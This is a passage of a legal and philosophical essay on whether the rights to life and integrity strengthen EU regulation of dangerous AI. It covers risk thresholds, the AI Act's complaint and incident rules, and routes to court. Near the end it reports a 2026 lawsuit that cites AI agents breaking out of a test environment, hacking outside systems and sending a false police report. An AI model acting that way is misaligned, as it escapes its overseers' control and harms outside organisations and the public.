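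Physical injury can be measured in much the same way as death, but the critics' argument is stronger for mental integrity. A doctor can diagnose depression, but it is much harder to say how severe the harm is when a chatbot gradually weakens a teenager's ability to make up her own mind, or how likely that harm is per conversation. Small effects can also accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may do very little to a user's mental health but thousands of them may do a good deal. A provider that assessed messages one at a time would find almost no harm. Article 9 does not require even that assessment for most companion chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems.

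The most serious remaining objection concerns who decides what risk is acceptable, because better measurement would not remove it. The provider pays for extra safety, while other people bear the residual risk. An independent body will examine the maker's reasoning for the infusion pump, but the provider of an AI system that manages a gas network assesses its own compliance, against criteria for acceptable risk that it has set itself. The European Court of Human Rights leaves states a choice of means, so self-assessment probably does not by itself breach the framework duty. But it makes the duty depend heavily on inspections after sale, by authorities that many governments have been slow to set up.

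Lawmakers could answer much of this objection without abandoning risk management. A public body could set the highest acceptable risk of death for each kind of system and require providers to report their system's risk for the worst-affected group as well as for the average user. Where no harmonised standard exists or is expected soon, the Commission could try to do this through common specifications. Choosing a limit would still be uncomfortable, but people who disagreed with it would know whom to challenge.

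## The view that rights language adds nothing to safety rules

A public limit on how often an infusion pump may kill a patient would be a safety rule that lawmakers could adopt without mentioning the right to life. Sceptics about rights language may want strict rules like this for AI, but they doubt that the right adds anything to them, because everything a regulator needs to know to decide about the pump has to come from other sources.

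### Recital 48 and the redundancy argument

The EU's AI Act explicitly protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights. Under recital 52 of the adopted text, a system used in one of the listed sensitive areas belongs in the high-risk tier if it seriously threatens either. An official who fears that the AI controlling a gas network could kill people can therefore rely on health and safety without invoking the Charter.

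Recital 48 appears to support the sceptics further. It describes the impact on Charter rights as "of particular relevance" in classifying a system as high-risk, and then lists about fifteen rights. The list begins with human dignity (Article 1 of the Charter) and skips to private life (Article 7). It includes consumer protection, intellectual property and good administration, but neither the right to life nor the right to integrity. Children's rights and environmental protection follow in separate sentences. Lawmakers have not changed the text since, according to *Recital 48*, a copy published by the compliance company Holistic AI.

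The omission does not remove AI from the scope of either right. The list is open, since it begins "Those rights include", and a recital could not cancel a Charter right anyway. Recital 7 says the rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the Charter as a whole. The drafters most likely thought of death as a safety matter. Recital 47, just before the list, covers robots and diagnostic systems and notes the high stakes for "life and health" in medicine. Recitals 55 and 58 use nearly the same phrase to explain why AI in critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch is high-risk.

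For the right to life, then, the gap in recital 48 makes little difference to which systems are high-risk, but it could matter more for the right to integrity. A chatbot could leave a teenager dependent on it without making her ill, and a safety engineer might not recognise that as damage to her health. An official who used recital 48 as a checklist would have to fit that harm under private life or children's rights. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since they relied on the right to integrity when they banned AI systems for non-consensual sexual images.

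### What a right adds when the statute changes

Defenders of rights language reply that a legislature can amend a statute by its ordinary procedure, whereas changing the Charter would take the agreement of every member state. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for example, postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI inside products is high-risk. Under recital 7, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify. The omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where the older law on a product gives equivalent protection.

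The lawmakers who amended the AI Act wrote that they were not reducing the level of protection. If they were wrong, someone relying only on the Act would have no legal complaint, because the amended Act is now the law. The Charter gives a court a standard outside the Act for reviewing it.

The right to life can also help courts interpret unclear wording. Suppose a hospital ventilator contains AI that adjusts the air flow to save oxygen, and the maker argues that this is only performance optimisation, although a fault could suffocate a patient. EU courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter where the wording allows, so the right to life would be a reason to choose the reading that keeps the software under the high-risk rules.

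These are real differences from a bare safety rule, but they depend on somebody bringing a case and on a judge finding the change serious enough. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024), which favours regulation based on rights, accepts that the Act's commitment to the Charter does not adequately guarantee that some rights will be enforced, partly because of the long-running dispute over whether the EU or national constitutions should protect fundamental rights. It proposes interpreting the Act through the EU's founding values, such as human dignity and the rule of law. That is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, who will find "human dignity" at least as vague as "everyone has the right to life".

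The same article argues more convincingly that rights are better than the technology industry's voluntary codes of ethics, of which one researcher counted at least 84. Companies can adopt such codes to avoid regulation, and nobody can enforce them. But safety rules are binding too, so this argument supports law over ethics codes and doesn't settle whether the law should use the language of rights.

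### Deaths from delay

Even if the right to life can constrain a legislature, it might not specify what the legislature should do. The Charter article prescribes no acceptable error rate or test. AI also saves lives, and recital 4 of the AI Act lists healthcare first among the fields that stand to benefit. If a government delays a medical system to make it safer, patients whom the system would have saved may die, and their families could also invoke the right to life.

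The choice between releasing an AI system now and testing it further can be close, as an invented case shows. A system that reads brain scans would save 200 stroke patients a year whom doctors now diagnose too late, but its mistakes would kill 20 a year. Another year of testing would cut the fatal mistakes to 10 a year. Hospitals expect a better product to replace the system ten years from now.

- If hospitals start at once, the system saves 180 lives a year on balance, or 1,800 over ten years.
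- If they wait a year for the test, it saves 190 a year for nine years, or 1,710.

Waiting for the test means 90 fewer lives saved. But suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the system works badly outside the hospitals where its maker developed it. If so, it would cause 200 more deaths than it prevented each year, and three years would pass before anyone noticed. The test would reveal the problem in time to keep the system out of use. The expected number of lives saved is 1,320 without the test (four-fifths of 1,800, minus one-fifth of 600) and 1,368 with it. A modest doubt about the evidence therefore changes the better choice from skipping the test to running it, and the calculation does not rely on the right to life.

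Critics of precautionary regulation think officials habitually get this comparison wrong because they notice the harm a product does but overlook the harm of not having it. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make this argument in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They say that rules based on speculative harms make AI more expensive and delay its benefits. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments generally allow new technology and add guardrails where they prove necessary. They assume that most innovations carry modest, reversible risks. That default is reasonable for software that recommends films, but less so for the brain scanner, because correcting the product after three years cannot help patients who have already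 died.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was concerned with much more powerful systems. In *Accelerating AI* (2010) he argued against banning or heavily regulating AI research, partly because other countries would carry on and gain an advantage over any that stopped. He wanted governments to support research into AI that would be safe for humans. His objection has some force against a European halt to training large models, but less against testing a hospital product, since EU product rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

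Courts can apply the right to life without choosing a number, which is the best reply to the charge of vagueness. In *Budayeva*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted Russia for ignoring warnings without giving reasons, but did not decide how strong the dam should have been. A court reviewing the decision on the brain scanner could similarly examine whether the regulator had any evidence for the 1 in 5 estimate, had looked at errors in different groups of patients, and had considered letting doctors use the system during the test while still reading every scan themselves. The omnibus makes such intermediate options easier by extending the AI Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards.

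The right to life does not support caution and speed equally, at least in the existing case law. The Court gives states more leeway over natural hazards, such as mudslides, than over man-made dangers. A stroke that kills a patient while the regulator waits is closer to a natural hazard, whereas an approved scanner that kills a patient is a man-made danger that the state has allowed. The family of the patient killed by the scanner would therefore probably have the stronger claim. Castro and McLaughlin would see this as the bias they complain of, and on the figures in the first version of the example they would be right.

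Review of this kind can also miss a bad decision that is well documented. A court that examines only evidence and reasons will catch an authority that ignored a warning, but it may not catch one that weighed the warning carefully and still chose badly.

### Russian roulette and toast

The legal argument about numbers rests on a philosophical one about whether a right against risk makes sense at all. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death. If people have a right not to be exposed to any such risk, driving violates it, and so does most of what people do. If the right covers only large risks, it needs a threshold, which the idea of a right to life does not provide.

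In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate the person's rights. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* quotes the passage. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the problem of paralysis, and Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff treated it as the central difficulty in their 2012 survey of the ethics of imposing risk.

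Smith (2024) shows in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that it is also hard to give up the right against risk imposition altogether. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, and the gun does not fire. The neighbour is unhurt and never finds out. Still, no amount of enjoyment could justify what the man did, and a witness could have used force to stop him, which suggests that he violated a right. Yet the same man also exposes his neighbour to a tiny risk of dying in a fire when he makes toast, and nobody has a right that others not make toast.

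A risk threshold fails to separate the two acts once the numbers change. Suppose a risk violates someone's rights only if it is above 1 in 500,000. The man now picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The risk to the neighbour is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the act is still outrageous.

Smith's second case, which he takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, bears more directly on AI. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful dose. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people downstream each have a 1 in a million chance. If imposing a risk violates a person's rights only above a threshold between those two figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, although dumping in the river harms one person on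 average and dumping in the pond only 0.001. A popular chatbot is like the river case because its risk to any single user may fall below the threshold while its total risk is large.

McCarthy concludes that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since even a wish for toast would be enough. Lawyers already treat privacy much as McCarthy treats risk, by asking for a justification whenever someone interferes with it. The right to life also lets a state consider costs when it protects people from others, because the state need not take on a disproportionate burden, so something like McCarthy's view already applies there.

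Nozick suggested that roulette differs from running trains because it has no value for society and is not a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this explains the difference, since making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. Nozick's suggestion would also count against a new AI system merely because it was unfamiliar, and that objection would fade as people got used to the system, even if it had become no safer.

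In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) defends a claim against being harmed that needs no probability threshold, because it depends on what actually happens. She applies it even to freak accidents, such as when a man flips his light switch and this burns his neighbour through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted. Thomson holds that the man infringed his neighbour's claim, although he was not at fault. Liability without fault for defective products follows a similar logic. But a regulator has to decide whether to approve an infusion pump before knowing which patients it will kill.

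### Whether Oberdiek escapes the dilemma

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing someone to a risk can be wrong even if it never causes injury, because it can damage the person's autonomy. He compares it to setting a trap on a path, which takes away a walker's option of stepping there safely, even if the walker happens to go round the trap and never learns that it existed. A drunk driver likewise reduces what other road users can safely do.

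This account avoids the first half of the dilemma. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk reduces autonomy in a way that matters. For example, a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. Driving, making toast and most uses of AI can therefore remain permissible.

Loss of options may not be the real wrong. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's 2017 book *Imposing Risk* for Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does. The patient has lost no particular safe option but still has good reason to complain. An earlier Jotwell review of Oberdiek's work raises a different doubt. Someone points a gun at an unsuspecting diner and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. Once the danger has passed, the diner has all the options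 he had before. The infusion pump resembles the sponge more than the trap, because a patient lying in bed can do nothing to make the pump safer.

The second half of the dilemma remains, because somebody still has to decide how much loss of autonomy is too much in cases between the trap in the forest and the trap on the doorstep. In the book, Oberdiek proposes a test from contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible if people could not reasonably reject a principle allowing it. The test considers each person's own benefits and burdens, and he resists adding them up across people. He also wants those who impose a risk to describe it in its gravest form, so a mining company would consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average risk for everyone in coal country.

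That instruction is useful for AI. The maker of the pump that mainly endangers patients with a rare genetic condition would have to justify the risk to those patients rather than to the average patient, and they could reasonably reject a design that lacked a cheap safeguard. But Simons asks how detailed the description should be, and whether it should single out miners who are inattentive or already ill. He also wishes Oberdiek had been more specific about the threshold. Smith similarly finds that accounts of risk as a harm to autonomy restate the problem without offering an immediate solution.

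Oberdiek therefore resolves only half of the dilemma. He gives a reason for having a threshold and says whose point of view should count in setting it, but he does not set one. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone produces an adequate threshold.

Others are more hopeful. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends two principles that take account of the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. Smith would measure risk by whether a harm would be a normal result of the act, as well as by its probability. A toaster fire needs a special explanation, while a shot from a randomly spun revolver does not. By that measure, lethal advice from a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, and occasionally gives such advice, might be closer to the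 revolver shot than to the toaster fire.

The paralysis problem is less serious for the Charter than for moral philosophy, because the philosophers are mostly discussing what one person may do to another, whereas the legal right to life is primarily a right against public authorities. Whether it also binds companies is a separate dispute. A state can reduce the danger from cars without banning them by setting speed limits, testing drivers and inspecting brakes, and the framework duty requires it to have rules of that sort. The right therefore requires the legislature to set a threshold and officials to enforce it. The sceptics are correct that this leaves open how strict the speed limit should be.

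### Harms that human rights miss

The redundancy argument assumes that safety rules already cover the harms that matter. Hin-Yan Liu of the University of Copenhagen criticises rights language for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* (2021), he worries about harms that no existing framework has recognised. He considers familiar problems such as discrimination easier, because human rights lawyers already have names for them. He expects worse from what he calls new affordances, meaning things that AI enables people to do to one another.

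Liu relies on a distinction between damage and injury. Damage becomes an injury only when the law recognises it, and until then nobody has to ask who is responsible. Human rights law therefore excludes some harms from the start. The ban on torture and degrading treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum severity. Liu also fears that people now think about harm only in terms of human rights, so suffering that does not fit a listed right gets no response.

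His criticism is weakest for the right to life, because no legal system has trouble recognising death as an injury. It is stronger for mental integrity, where an AI system might gradually change what millions of people want or believe without doing anything severe to any of them. Judges can extend rights to new conditions, and the Strasbourg court has long called the Convention a "living instrument". But judges do this case by case, and somebody has to describe the harm before bringing a case.

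An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2025) also finds gaps in the legal instruments that the EU and others have adopted for AI, and proposes an international AI Bill of Human Rights to fill them. Liu would presumably regard a longer list of rights as another filter. He wants a continuous search for problems that nobody has yet named, and several different kinds of protection, so that one may stop a harm that another misses. On that view, product safety law, liability and the right to life are all worth keeping because each will fail to catch some harms.

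## Who can enforce the right to life over unsafe AI

The right to life can address harms that safety rules miss, but only if someone can bring a case. As of December 2026, no judgment or formal complaint against an AI system or its developer appears to rely on Article 2 of the Charter or the matching article of the Convention. The closest judgment cited in the Council of Europe handbook on AI is probably *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which Moscow police apparently used facial recognition to find a man who had protested alone on the metro. He won on privacy and freedom of expression.

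Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about paid leave, climate targets and air pollution. These are the main routes:

| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter right in a private dispute (horizontal effect) | A party to a dispute that EU law governs | A company | A ruling that sets aside a national law blocking the claim |
| Direct action in the EU courts | Someone whom the measure concerns individually | The EU institutions | Annulment of the measure, or damages |
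| Claim in a national court | Usually someone whom the failure affects | A member state | An order to act, damages under strict conditions, or a reference to the Court of Justice |
| Application to Strasbourg | A victim who has tried the national courts first | A state | A finding of a violation, sometimes with compensation |
| Complaint under the AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | The maker or user of an AI system | An investigation, which may lead to correction, withdrawal or a fine |
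| Representative action | An approved consumer organisation | A company | An injunction, or compensation for consumers |

### Companies

The Charter is addressed to public authorities, but the Court of Justice has allowed people to invoke some Charter rights against private parties. Three employment judgments show when it does so.

In *AMS* (2014), an association in Marseille refused to accept a union representative because, under French law, it had too few employees to need one. French law did not count people on subsidised contracts, who made up most of the association's workforce. An EU directive required France to count them, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. The union therefore relied on Article 27 of the Charter, which guarantees workers information and consultation. The Court held that nobody can enforce Article 27 against an employer without more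 specific legislation, because the article applies only under conditions that EU and national law lay down.

In *Egenberger* (2018), a claimant with no religion applied for a temporary job at a German Protestant charity, which required church membership and did not interview her. German law gave churches wide freedom to decide which jobs needed a believer. The Court held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter and the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 need no further legislation to take effect. If the German court could not interpret national law in line with EU law, it had to set the national law aside, even though the employer was private.

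In *Bauer* (2018), two German widows asked their late husbands' employers, one of them private, to pay for leave the men had not taken. Under German law, the entitlement ended with the worker's death. The Court held that the right to paid annual leave in Article 31(2) is mandatory and unconditional, so the private employer had to pay. It also held that private parties can have duties under the Charter even though Article 51 lists only the EU institutions and the member states.

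The Court of Justice appears never to have ruled on whether Article 2 has this effect. The right to life is a good candidate because its wording is at least as mandatory as that of the right to paid leave, and Article 2 does not make it depend on national law. Article 3 does not make the general right to physical and mental integrity depend on national law either.

The difficulty is defining the company's corresponding duty. In *Bauer*, the Court pointed out that a worker's right to paid leave by its nature implies an employer's duty to grant it, and a directive had already set the minimum at four weeks. The right to life implies just as clearly that a company may not kill people, but criminal law already covers that. For AI, the useful duty would be to take adequate precautions, and Article 2 does not specify any. A judge could use the AI Act and technical standards to define them, but seems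 more likely to hold, as in *AMS*, that the right needs more specific legislation first.

Even a favourable ruling might achieve little. In *Egenberger* and *Bauer*, EU law already governed the dispute, and the Charter removed a national rule that obstructed the claim. Suppose the infusion pump kills a patient in a country that is late in transposing the new product liability directive and still does not treat software as a product. The family could argue that Article 2 requires the court to ignore that limit. But Article 2 does not mention liability without fault, so the argument would probably fail, as the union's did. The family would have a stronger case against a national rule that barred every claim over the death, because Article 47 would also support them.

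The Court decides right by right whether a Charter right has direct effect, meaning that people can rely on it in court without other legislation, and in *Bauer* it found that one did. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too broad in advising the Irish government that most Charter rights lack direct effect. It also infers, with some hesitation, that the AI Act would override those rights in litigation. That is wrong, because the Charter ranks above the Act. A person may be unable to invoke a Charter right against a company, but a court can still annul part of the Act for violating that right.

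### The EU institutions

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a private person can ask the EU courts to annul legislation only if it concerns that person directly and individually. This condition applies to anyone who thinks the AI Act fails to protect life and wants to sue the institutions that wrote it and then postponed its high-risk rules.

The Court defined "individually" in *Plaumann* (1963). Plaumann, a German importer, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the customs duty on clementines. The Court held that Plaumann had standing only if the decision affected it because of attributes peculiar to it or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Plaumann had no standing because anyone could start importing clementines.

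Under this test, strangely, the more people a law puts at risk of death, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it.

In the *Carvalho* climate case (2021), ten families from the EU, Kenya and Fiji and a Swedish association of young Sami challenged the EU's target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. They wanted a cut of 50 to 60 per cent and relied on several Charter rights, including the right to life. They argued that climate change affects each person differently, so each of them was individually concerned. The Court answered that this reasoning would give standing to almost anybody and make the requirement of individual concern meaningless. It added that alleging a violation of fundamental rights was not enough. The families had also claimed damages in the form of an order for deeper cuts, but the Court rejected that claim because it aimed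 at the same result as their challenge to the target. The Court therefore never considered whether the target was adequate.

A patient who challenged the postponement of the high-risk rules would fail in the same way, and the two-month deadline for a challenge has passed. The test is looser for non-legislative measures that need no further implementation, because the applicant has to show only direct concern. The Commission's common specifications, which can replace harmonised standards, might qualify. But the patient would have to show that the specification itself changed her legal position, and the provider usually makes the choices that affect her.

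The other way to attack an EU law is through a national court. A woman who lives beside a gas network run by an AI system could try it as follows:

1. She asks the national authority to enforce the Act's high-risk requirements against the system.
2. The authority refuses, because those requirements do not apply until December 2027.
3. She challenges the refusal in a national court and argues that the postponement violates her right to life.
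4. If the national court seriously doubts that the postponement is valid, it has to refer the question to the Court of Justice, since no national court may declare an EU law invalid.

She does not have to satisfy *Plaumann*, but she needs a national law that allows her to challenge the refusal and a judge who shares her doubts, because she cannot make a reference herself. If the Court struck down the postponement, everyone in the EU would benefit. The Court is more likely to accept the lawmakers' reasons for the delay, but it would at least have to examine them, which it did not do for the families in *Carvalho*.

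### Member states

People can also use national courts to hold a member state to the Charter, provided the state was implementing EU law. In these cases the state clearly owes the duty, and the dispute is mostly about remedies.

A person can claim damages from a state for a breach of EU law if three conditions are met: the rule was intended to give rights to individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the damage. The claim in *JP* (2022) failed on the first condition. A man living in the Paris region sought €21 million from the French state, saying that air pollution above the EU's legal limits had ruined his health. The Court of Justice accepted that the limits were clear and binding, but held that they served the general aim of protecting public health and the environment and did not give individuals a right to compensation. Advocate General Juliane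 Kokott had advised the Court to reach the opposite conclusion.

Under the ruling, French law could still make the state liable under less strict conditions. Residents can also still ask a court to order the authorities to draw up an air quality plan, as the Court had held in *Janecek* (2008).

After *JP*, a person injured by an AI system that a state failed to inspect properly may struggle to win damages from that state. Like the air quality directives in *JP*, the AI Act's duties on supervision protect health and safety in general, so a court might well conclude that they give individuals no right to damages. The claimant could answer that the Act, unlike the directives, is also meant to protect fundamental rights. Or she could base her claim on Article 2 of the Charter, which undoubtedly gives individuals a right, but she would then have to prove that the poor inspection was a serious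 breach of that right and that a better inspection would have prevented her injury.

Lawmakers can change such a result. The EU's 2024 air quality directive, which member states must transpose by 11 December 2026, entitles people to compensation for damage to their health where authorities broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Act has no comparable article.

Anyone who loses in the national courts can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. The Court can find a violation and award compensation, and the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, then supervises whether the state carries out the judgment. The applicant has to be a victim, which is a hard requirement to meet when everyone shares the danger.

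The Strasbourg court is also slow. Its judgments came eleven years after the methane explosion in *Öneryıldız*, ten years after the shooting in *Osman*, and eight years after the mudslide in *Budayeva*. After a delay that long, an AI company would have replaced the model in question many times.

A further obstacle is that a government might defend weak AI safety rules by pointing to EU law, since the AI Act leaves member states little room for stricter ones. In *Bosphorus* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that where EU law leaves a state no discretion, the Court will presume that the state has respected the Convention, unless the protection of rights was manifestly deficient. An applicant would have to overcome this presumption to challenge the content of the rules, but not to challenge a state's failure to enforce them, because states have plenty of discretion over inspections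 and investigations.

### Complaints and incident reports under the AI Act

The easiest way to seek enforcement is to complain under Article 85 of the AI Act. Anyone with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The complainant can be a company or a campaign group and need not have suffered harm. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can then examine the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties.

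A person who complains to an authority under the AI Act has no right to a decision. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no specific right to sue if the authority does nothing. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a person whose complaint has gone unanswered for three months can sue the data protection authority. A complainant under the AI Act can bring a similar case only if ordinary administrative law in her country allows it.

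A complaint must also concern an infringement, and most of the Act's safety requirements do not apply yet. Someone could complain today that a companion chatbot manipulates its users into hurting themselves, because that may be a prohibited practice. But a complaint that the gas network's AI lacks proper risk management would have no legal basis until December 2027.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, so complaints about them work differently. Companies that build on a model may complain to the office about its provider, but the Act gives ordinary users no equivalent right. When the same company makes both the model and the chatbot that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. A user's complaint about the chatbot would therefore probably go to the office.

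Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the AI Act applies to incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations.

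Article 73 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. If a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and within 10 days at the latest. Before telling the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

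A report that an AI system has caused a death establishes what the authorities knew. The family in *Osman* lost their right-to-life claim largely because they could not prove such knowledge. A market surveillance authority that has received two reports of deaths from the same system could hardly claim, after a third death, that it did not know of the risk. A well-documented complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act would have much the same effect, even if the authority never answered it.

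But the Act treats death as a matter of safety rather than fundamental rights. Its definition of a serious incident lists death or serious harm to health separately from breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. When the authority receives a report of such a breach, it must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. It has no such duty when the report is about a death, and the family has no right to see the report.

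Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. The maker of the infusion pump would report a fatal overdose under the older medical device rules, which also allow at most 10 days. Those rules already apply, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act will have little practical effect until the high-risk classification starts to apply.

Article 77 of the AI Act allows bodies that protect fundamental rights to demand documentation that companies keep under the Act. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The article covers high-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as the one running the gas network, but not AI in products such as the pump. Each body must also stay within its own mandate. According to the Future of Life Institute, Austria and Spain have each named about 20 bodies, whereas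 Hungary has named only its data protection authority. A data protection authority could examine what the gas network's software does with customers' data, but it would struggle to justify investigating whether the software might cause an explosion.

It is unclear who should decide how the right to life relates to product safety. Lewis and colleagues list the relationship between Articles 2 and 3 of the Charter and the health and safety rules among the AI Act's unresolved questions. They suggest putting the question first to the notified bodies, the organisations that test and certify products, and then to the market surveillance authority, though neither has much experience with human rights law.

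Article 82, which lets an authority act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, comes closest to the operational duty. The authority must first consult the relevant rights body, but once it has found a risk, it must order the company to remove the danger. A provider could not defend itself by showing that it had judged the residual risk acceptable.

The right to life might make a practical difference when a dangerous system infringes nothing. Article 85 does not allow complaints about such a system, but anyone can send the authority evidence of the danger. If the evidence shows a real and immediate risk to life and the authority does not evaluate the system, the sender could ask a national court to review that inaction and argue that Article 82 and the right to life both required a response. The court would normally order no more than a proper investigation, but that may be more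 useful than damages years later if the system is still in use.

### How many states have an authority

All of this depends on the member state having appointed an authority to write to, which it had to do by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had named both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees testing bodies: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. All 27 had named their bodies for fundamental rights under Article 77.

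The number has risen since. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July and gives the Federal Network Agency the central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The lower house of the Polish parliament passed a law in June. At least ten of the 27 states is therefore a safe estimate for December 2026, and the true figure may be a few higher.

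An authority that exists in law may still be unable to handle a complaint. Danish law has named the country's authorities since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Danes still had no complaint route and that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. The two accounts conflict, most likely because the law named authorities for only some of the Act's rules.

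The lack of a supervisory authority is also the easiest failure to prove, because a court would only have to find that the state had nobody to supervise the technology. It would not have to judge the technology itself. In *Öneryıldız*, the lack of coherent supervision was a large part of Turkey's violation. A bereaved family would still have to show that an authority might have prevented the death. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state without showing that anyone has been hurt, but nobody can force it to do so.

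### Actions by consumer organisations

Few individuals can afford to sue an AI company, but Directive 2020/1828 lets consumer organisations approved by a member state sue on their behalf. They can bring these representative actions against a business that infringes any EU law listed in the directive's annex. The annex includes product liability law, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to it.

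The organisation can seek compensation for a group of consumers or an injunction to stop the infringement. For an injunction, it does not have to show that any consumer has suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. That makes the injunction the best private tool against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. An organisation that believed a companion chatbot used prohibited manipulative techniques could ask a court to stop their use immediately throughout the product.

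The Charter is not on the list, so the organisation must base its action on an infringement of the AI Act or another listed law. It could cite the rights to life and integrity only to support its reading of that law. The directive also protects only consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. It would not help a warehouse worker injured by a robot, and it is poorly suited to cases where a public body, such as the police, uses the system on people who have not bought anything.

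### Lawsuits in California and Florida

The broadest attempt so far to stop dangerous AI in court relies on business law. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

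*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, begins with incidents from the previous few months. AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform, and others got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these incidents involved a death. The complaint's introduction supports its claim of a danger to life mainly with the companies' own forecasts, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

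The legal claim is that the companies violate California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The groups object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
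- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to control

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger a whole community. No court had ruled on any of these arguments by mid-November.

The plaintiffs had good reasons to choose the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses directly and allows a court to forbid a practice. The US Constitution protects life against the government but not against companies, and in *DeShaney* (1989) the Supreme Court held that it generally does not oblige a state to protect people from private violence. Standing is also easier to establish under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition by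 spending resources to counter the unlawful practice. Swenson reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to do this.

The same groups could not bring this case in the EU courts, because under *Plaumann* they could not challenge the AI Act, and they cannot sue private companies there. In a national court, they would need approval as consumer organisations, and the case would have to involve a breach of a law on the EU's list. Training a more capable model does not obviously breach any of those laws.

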